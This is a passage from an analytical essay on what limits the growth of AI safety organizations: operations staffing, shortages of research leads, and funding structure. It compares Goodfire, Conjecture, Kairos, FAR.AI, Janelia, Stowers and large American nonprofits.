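The twelve-person nonprofit could run short of operations staff well before communication becomes a problem. If supporting each member of the research staff takes five hours a week, two operations staff who each work 40 hours a week can support 16 people. With 15 research staff, they have five hours a week left. If recruiting and setting up each new employee takes 60 hours, hiring five people in a year takes nearly six hours a week, slightly more than they have.

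Suppose the nonprofit then hires a fourth lead and four more researchers but can't find a third operations worker. The 20 research staff need 100 hours of support a week, and the two operations workers can provide only 80. If the leads cover the other 20 hours, they lose the time needed to supervise four researchers. The shortage of half an operations worker would therefore cancel the supervision capacity gained by hiring the fourth lead.

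*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes operations jobs as among the hardest to fill, but its evidence is thin because it relies partly on five unpublished interviews and on anecdotes. Organizations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, but they want program managers who already know it. For senior posts, they mostly find people who have either experience or commitment to AI safety, but not both. A vacancy for a head of operations may therefore stop the whole organization from growing.

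Nonprofits may cause some of this shortage themselves. A firm of 17 people seldom expects the person who runs payroll to know much about its research. In small safety organizations, almost every operations job requires some familiarity with the field, partly because one person handles several kinds of work. A larger organization can separate the accounting from the work that needs this knowledge and hire an ordinary accountant. The shortage may therefore be worse for a nonprofit of 17 people than for one of 60.

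### Too few large nonprofits

In Teichman's interviews for MATS, headcount rules held back a few larger organizations, a problem typical of large employers. But the published account doesn't identify these organizations, which may have been AI companies or government bodies. A ten-person safety team at a large AI company can face a hiring freeze unrelated to the team's own size.

Few independent safety nonprofits have been large enough to test the other limits. MIRI's research team grew to about 20 people, and METR had 35 staff in August. Suppose a quarter of nonprofits would have serious trouble with coordination at 50 people. If only three had grown that large, there would be a 42% chance (0.75³) that none of them had that trouble. Some organizations also split while still small, as ARC and METR did, so nobody finds out how well they would have worked as one organization.

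The claim that these limits come later may therefore mean only that nobody has observed them yet. Redwood and Resolution now have enough money to grow past 50 people. Records of how much time their leads spend coordinating with each other, and how often one group waits for another, would be better evidence than their staff numbers.

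## Other research institutes and for-profit safety companies as a test

Few safety nonprofits have grown past 50 people, but other organizations share only some of their circumstances. A typical safety nonprofit relies on large, irregular grants, has no customers, works in a field where researchers disagree about what to study, and depends on a few research leads. If one of these differences from ordinary firms affects growth, an organization without it should grow differently from safety nonprofits.

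Goodfire and Conjecture are AI safety companies with investors, but the science they work on is as unsettled as any nonprofit's. Kairos is a nonprofit with the same main funder as Redwood, but it trains people for the field instead of doing research. FAR.AI does research with grants from several large funders.

Kairos and FAR.AI published their own staff numbers. Goodfire's numbers are rougher because they come from Longterm Wiki, which compiles data on AI organizations, and TrueUp, which tracks jobs at technology companies.

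| Organization | Main source of money | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Venture investors | $7 million (2024), $50 million (2025), $150 million (2026) | Founded June 2024; about 39 in early 2026; 40 in mid-2026 |
| Conjecture | Venture investors | $10 million | Three founders in late 2021 |
| Kairos | Coefficient Giving | $0.9 million (2024), $50 million for two years (2026) | 3 in January 2026; 12 later that year; aiming for 18 by December |
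| FAR.AI | Several foundations and funds | Over $30 million committed in 2025 | 15 researchers in January 2026, aiming for more than 30 within a year; over 40 staff of all kinds |

The funding announcements from Goodfire, Kairos and FAR.AI mention no layoffs, though organizations seldom discuss layoffs when they announce new money.

### Companies with investors

In *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, Deng (2024) described Goodfire as a company that would sell developers tools for finding and fixing faults inside AI models. Less than a year after its founding, Goodfire raised another $50 million, with Anthropic among the investors (Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). In February 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

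Goodfire therefore hired about 39 people in less than two years. Redwood's research staff never exceeded 15 in its first two years, and MIRI took two decades to build a research team of 20. Goodfire's figure includes people who don't do research, so the difference in research staff is smaller than it looks. Still, Goodfire's growth is evidence against the idea that an unsettled science limits an organization to a dozen people.

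Goodfire's staffing in the months after the $150 million round suggests the opposite. At $400,000 a person, that money alone could employ 40 people for more than nine years, yet the staff seems to have stayed at about 40 until the middle of the year. Goodfire may have been spending on computing instead, and a difference of one person between two trackers means little. It was certainly trying to hire, since TrueUp counted 23 open jobs. But nine of those were in marketing or sales and another four were in business operations and recruiting, so at most ten were for engineers or researchers.

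In its advertisement for one of the recruiting jobs, *Senior Founding Recruiter*, Goodfire writes that "small, talent-dense teams win" in this kind of research. The company may sincerely believe this, or it may be making the best of a shortage. Either way, it had plenty of money and did not plan to spend most of it on research staff.

Goodfire is not yet a good test of whether customers matter, because investors paid for its growth. It has partners such as Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, but TrueUp puts its total funding at $207 million, all raised within two years of its founding, when it can't have sold very much. A venture investor who backs unfinished interpretability research has to judge it much as a grantmaker does.

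Investors have one source of feedback that grantmakers lack, the price other people will pay for the company. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times as their staff tried to understand security breaches that OpenAI's AI had caused. At $5 billion, OpenAI would have paid four times what investors thought the company was worth in February, or $125 million for each of its 40 employees, though some of that would be for technology rather than people. A price that high suggests that interpretability can be worth a great deal to an AI company, although a buyer in an emergency isn't a neutral judge of research.

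Customers may also change what a company studies. Goodfire reports that it halved one model's false statements by using interpretability in training, and that it found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. A customer can check both results without knowing whether interpretability will make advanced AI safe. According to Longterm Wiki, Goodfire's use of interpretability in training has started a debate among safety researchers, some of whom worry that it will make interpretability less useful as an independent check on models. A nonprofit with no customers would face less pressure to take that risk.

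Companies with investors don't always raise this much money. Conjecture, founded in London by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, raised $10 million, about a twentieth of Goodfire's total. Much of the difference probably comes from timing, because Conjecture started a year before ChatGPT made investors far more interested in AI. Its early staff came mostly from EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, so, like the teams that joined Resolution, they already knew how to work together.

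Some for-profit safety companies share backers with nonprofits. Pablo's entry on Conjecture for the Effective Altruism Forum lists Sam Bankman-Fried among the company's investors. Eric Schmidt, whose foundation Schmidt Sciences supports FAR.AI, has invested in Goodfire.

### A nonprofit with a clearer task

Kairos (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving had committed $50 million to it over two years. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project* records a grant of $886,285 from the same foundation in October 2024, so the new commitment is more than fifty times as large. Kairos supports university groups, runs workshops and manages SPAR, a program that pairs beginners with mentors for a research project. Its staff may disagree about which people to train, but they can do this work without settling what it would mean for an AI system to have goals.

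Kairos grew from three people to 12 in less than a year. If each of the nine newcomers had needed 156 hours of teaching, as in the twelve-person example, the original three would have taught for 1,404 hours in total, or 12 hours a week each over nine months. The teaching probably took them less time, because how to run a workshop is quicker to explain than why a line of research failed, and the first people they hired could help teach the later ones.

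This is consistent with the idea that an agreed task makes growth easier, but the evidence is thin. Kairos's fourfold increase amounts to nine people, and Redwood hired at least as many in its first two years. Redwood's layoffs also came after its expansion, while most of Kairos's staff have been there for only a few months. Kairos says it has doubled in six months and plans to double again, to 24 people, in the next six. If it still wants that many in 2028, the evidence will be stronger.

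Before 2026, Kairos expanded its programs while hardly hiring anyone. The number of university organizers it supported rose from 15 a semester to more than 100, and SPAR grew fivefold after Kairos took it over. Kairos could do this with three employees because people outside the organization did most of the supervising. It had also adopted existing programs, which is about as close as a nonprofit comes to buying another firm. Kairos said at its launch that it had become the home of two such programs, and it later took over a series of workshops.

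Relying on outside mentors also moves the shortage of research leads to the mentors' own organizations. SPAR expects to accept more than 500 people in its current round. If each mentor takes four, it needs more than 125 mentors, many of whom would otherwise be supervising their own staff. Kairos now plans to hire research managers to help less experienced mentors, so it is starting to pay for supervision that it used to get from outsiders.

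Kairos's results are easier to count than a research nonprofit's. Kairos used an AI agent to search for where past participants now worked, checked the findings by hand, and found about 80 people in full-time jobs at organizations it considers central to AI safety. It acknowledges that it is hard to know how many would have got these jobs without its help. Whether employers hire these people is also a weaker test than sales would be, because many of the employers depend on the same funder as Kairos.

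Kairos also changed direction in February 2026, when it decided to broaden its work. It did so partly because it had come to think the field had a greater shortage of generalists, such as people who can run projects, than of researchers. It kept its old programs and hired more people for them. A research group that had given up on its main idea could hardly do the same. This difference is the best reason in the Kairos case to think the kind of work matters. An interpretability researcher may need a year to become useful in another area, while a workshop organizer can run a workshop for a different audience next month.

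The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task, however, because Coefficient also behaved differently in the two cases. Its staff had warned Redwood's chief executive about growing without a clear idea of the research. Five years later, they pushed Kairos to be ambitious and substantially shaped its plans. Kairos also lists more funding being available among its reasons for growing. The $50 million doesn't translate directly into staff, either. Even at $400,000 a person, 18 people would cost $7.2 million a year, less than a third of the $25 million available. Most of the rest will presumably pay for workshops, student groups, computing and new projects.

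### Several funders instead of one

Like Redwood, FAR.AI works in an unsettled science and needs leads. It differs mainly in having several substantial funders. In 2025 these also included the think tank Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a fund supported by the AI companies' industry body.

How much protection multiple funders give depends on their shares, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* gives only the total. Suppose FAR.AI has 40 staff costing $16 million a year. If five funders had promised $6 million each and one withdrew, the remaining $24 million would last a year and a half. If one of the five had promised $24 million of the total and withdrew, the remaining $6 million would last four and a half months. An organization with five funders can therefore be almost as exposed as one with a single funder.

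In January 2026, FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. If one in five of them is a lead, as in the twelve-person nonprofit when fully staffed, FAR.AI would need to go from three leads to six. At the rate assumed earlier, 12 researchers take four years to produce three new leads, so FAR.AI would have to hire most of the new leads from outside. It also planned to take at least 20 fellows a year. If each stayed three months, five would need a mentor at a time, which is more than one lead could supervise. Having several funders makes the payroll safer but doesn't ease the shortage of leads.

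FAR.AI's job advertisement *Recruiter* mentions more than 40 staff, who work on events, communications and operations as well as research and engineering. If FAR.AI had 40 staff when it had 15 researchers, well over half of them did other work, though the two counts may come from different months and FAR.AI may not count engineers as researchers. Goodfire's list of openings is similar. Both organizations seem to have found more room for new people outside research than in it. A shortage of research leads could explain this, but so could the staffing needs of any organization that runs conferences or sells a product.

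FAR.AI is a poor test of whether spreading the risk prevents contractions. It was founded in July 2022, four months before FTX collapsed, so it grew mostly after the worst shock to the field's funding. A nonprofit that already had a large payroll in November 2022 faced a harder test.

### Institutes with steady money

The Janelia Research Campus, in Virginia, has almost none of the funding trouble that safety nonprofits have. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity with an endowment of more than $20 billion, opened it in 2006 and pays for its research, so its scientists don't depend on winning outside grants. Yet Janelia deliberately keeps its groups small, with room for about half a dozen people under each leader, so that leaders can still do experiments themselves.

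With groups of that size, Janelia needs ten more group leaders to add 60 researchers, however much money it has. Steady funding removes the need to hire in bursts, but the number of leaders available to supervise still limits growth. The data on British biology groups give Janelia's policy some support, since they favor adding group leaders over enlarging groups.

Janelia could still choose to allow larger groups, as many university laboratories are two or three times the size. Biology also has far more trained people hoping to lead a laboratory than posts for them, so an institute with money can be selective. A safety nonprofit looking for its fourth lead has far fewer candidates to choose from. Janelia therefore shows that an institute with steady money still needs leads, but it doesn't show what happens when there are too few to hire.

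The Stowers Institute for Medical Research, in Missouri, employed nearly 300 people by 2007 and depended mainly on foundation money. Foster and Perreault (2007) suggest in *How Nonprofits Get Really Big* that Stowers could grow this large because the way to reach its goal was relatively clear but very expensive. In school reform, by contrast, people still disagree about how to reach the goal. On this view, foundations pay for very large organizations only when money is the main thing missing. A safety nonprofit with 300 research staff in groups of five would also need 60 leads.

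They admit that nobody can draw firm conclusions from so few examples. AI safety now looks like a counterexample, because its funding has grown despite the disagreement. That growth doesn't show whether Resolution and Redwood can use their large grants as well as Stowers did.

### How American nonprofits became large

Very few nonprofits of any kind become large. More than 200,000 opened in the United States between 1975 and 2008, and only 201 of them, or about one in a thousand, reached annual revenue of $50 million, not counting hospitals and universities (Bradach and Kim, 2016, *Why More Nonprofits Are Getting Bigger*).

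Foster and Perreault looked at an earlier group, the 144 nonprofits founded since 1970 that had reached $50 million by 2003, and found good financial data for 110. About 90% of these got most of their money from one kind of source, which on average supplied over 90% of the total. A 2024 update in the Stanford Social Innovation Review covers 297 nonprofits founded since 1990. The table shows the main source for those that had one.

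| Main source of money | 2007 study | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 40% | 40% |
| Fees and other earned income | 33% | 30% |
| Companies, mostly gifts of goods | 19% | 14% |
| Foundations and large donors | 2% | 12% |
| Small donations | 6% | 3% |

The 2% in the first study was two organizations, Stowers and a global health nonprofit. Foundations supplied only about 5% of all nonprofit funding in the fields covered, so we would expect few large nonprofits to depend on them. If 5% of the 101 nonprofits with a main source had depended on foundations, there would have been five instead of two. The true shortfall is probably larger, because foundations supply much more than 5% of the money for many small nonprofits, which have to find another source as they grow.

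By 2024, 33 large nonprofits depended mainly on gifts of $10,000 or more. The $50 million threshold had not risen with inflation, so it was somewhat easier to reach, but that can't explain a sixfold increase in the share. Of the 33, 28 had existed ten years earlier, and all but one of those already relied mainly on such gifts. Large gifts can therefore support a large organization for a long time. This stability partly reflects how the researchers chose their sample, though, since a nonprofit that lost its donors and shrank below $50 million would not be in it.

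These large nonprofits also usually got most of their money from one kind of funder, rather than from a single funder. Youth Villages, which helps troubled children, gets over 90% of its money from state governments, but from several departments in several states. A safety nonprofit that gets 90% of its money from Coefficient is at greater risk because it depends on one funder.

Foster and Perreault recommend that nonprofits that want to grow specialize in one kind of funding. Their evidence for this is weak without comparable figures for nonprofits that stayed small. In their later group of 201 large nonprofits, about 181 had one main source. If half of all nonprofits had one main source, those that did would have been about nine times as likely to become large as the rest. If 90% of all nonprofits had one, it would have made no difference. Kelley, Senbet and colleagues (2025) have since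 found that the great majority of American nonprofits of every size rely on a single kind of funding, which is closer to the 90% case.

Histories of individual organizations are more informative about how money affects growth. The American Kidney Fund never took in more than $6 million a year in its first 25 years. In 1996 a change in the law stopped medical providers from paying part of poor patients' dialysis costs, and the fund began raising money from companies to cover them. Its revenue passed $20 million in 2000 and reached nearly $70 million in 2004. A lack of money had clearly limited the fund's growth, but the fund also gained a simple new task that it could repeat for every patient.

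The charter school network KIPP is a closer parallel to a safety nonprofit with a big grant. It had two schools when Don and Doris Fisher, the founders of Gap, committed $15 million to help it expand across the country. KIPP no longer relies mainly on philanthropy. Unlike a new interpretability team, each new charter school brings in public money for its pupils, so a donor who pays for the opening doesn't have to pay for the school forever.

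A nonprofit can also have paying customers. One Acre Fund sells seeds and other supplies on credit to small farmers in Africa. Its managing director, Matt Forti, says it always meant to charge them, because "We want them to be our boss." It started with 38 Kenyan farmers in 2006 and now works with more than four million. Farmers' payments made up 43% of its revenue in 2015 and 65% in 2022. Donors paid much of the cost of entering new countries. One Acre Fund is a better example than Goodfire of growth under a market test. But farmers can see their harvest within a year, and no comparable group can tell whether a safety paper worked.

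### What a few chosen cases can separate

The comparisons support the difference in funding more strongly than the other three differences. The American studies cover hundreds of organizations, and both the Kidney Fund and KIPP grew quickly after they found a source that could pay for each further stage of growth. Goodfire, which has investors, outgrew most research nonprofits within two years. This difference may matter less in the next few years because recent grants are larger. Kairos and Resolution have raised sums that safety nonprofits could not have hoped for in 2021, though their grants still have to be renewed.

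The evidence on disagreement is much weaker. Only Kairos clearly lacks this problem, but its work is also easier to teach, its staff is small and its expansion is recent. Goodfire hired quickly despite the problem, so an unsettled science may be more likely to make growth wasteful than to prevent it. Staff numbers don't show which people turned out to be useful.

The effect of having no customers remains untested within AI safety, because investors rather than customers have funded the two companies. The effect of depending on research leads is also untested, because no organization in the comparison does safety research with plenty of leads to choose from. Goodfire, FAR.AI and Redwood all recruit from the same small group of experienced people, and Kairos borrows them as mentors.

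The choice of cases also understates how much a lack of money limits growth. Goodfire, Kairos and FAR.AI are easy to find because they announced large sums. A group of four that broke up after failing to raise $1 million leaves hardly any trace, even though a lack of money stopped its growth. Comparing applicants to the same funding round would be fairer, especially those that narrowly won a grant and those that narrowly missed one. A funder could count both groups' staff two years later, including organizations that had closed, and ask outside researchers to judge their work without knowing which had received grants.
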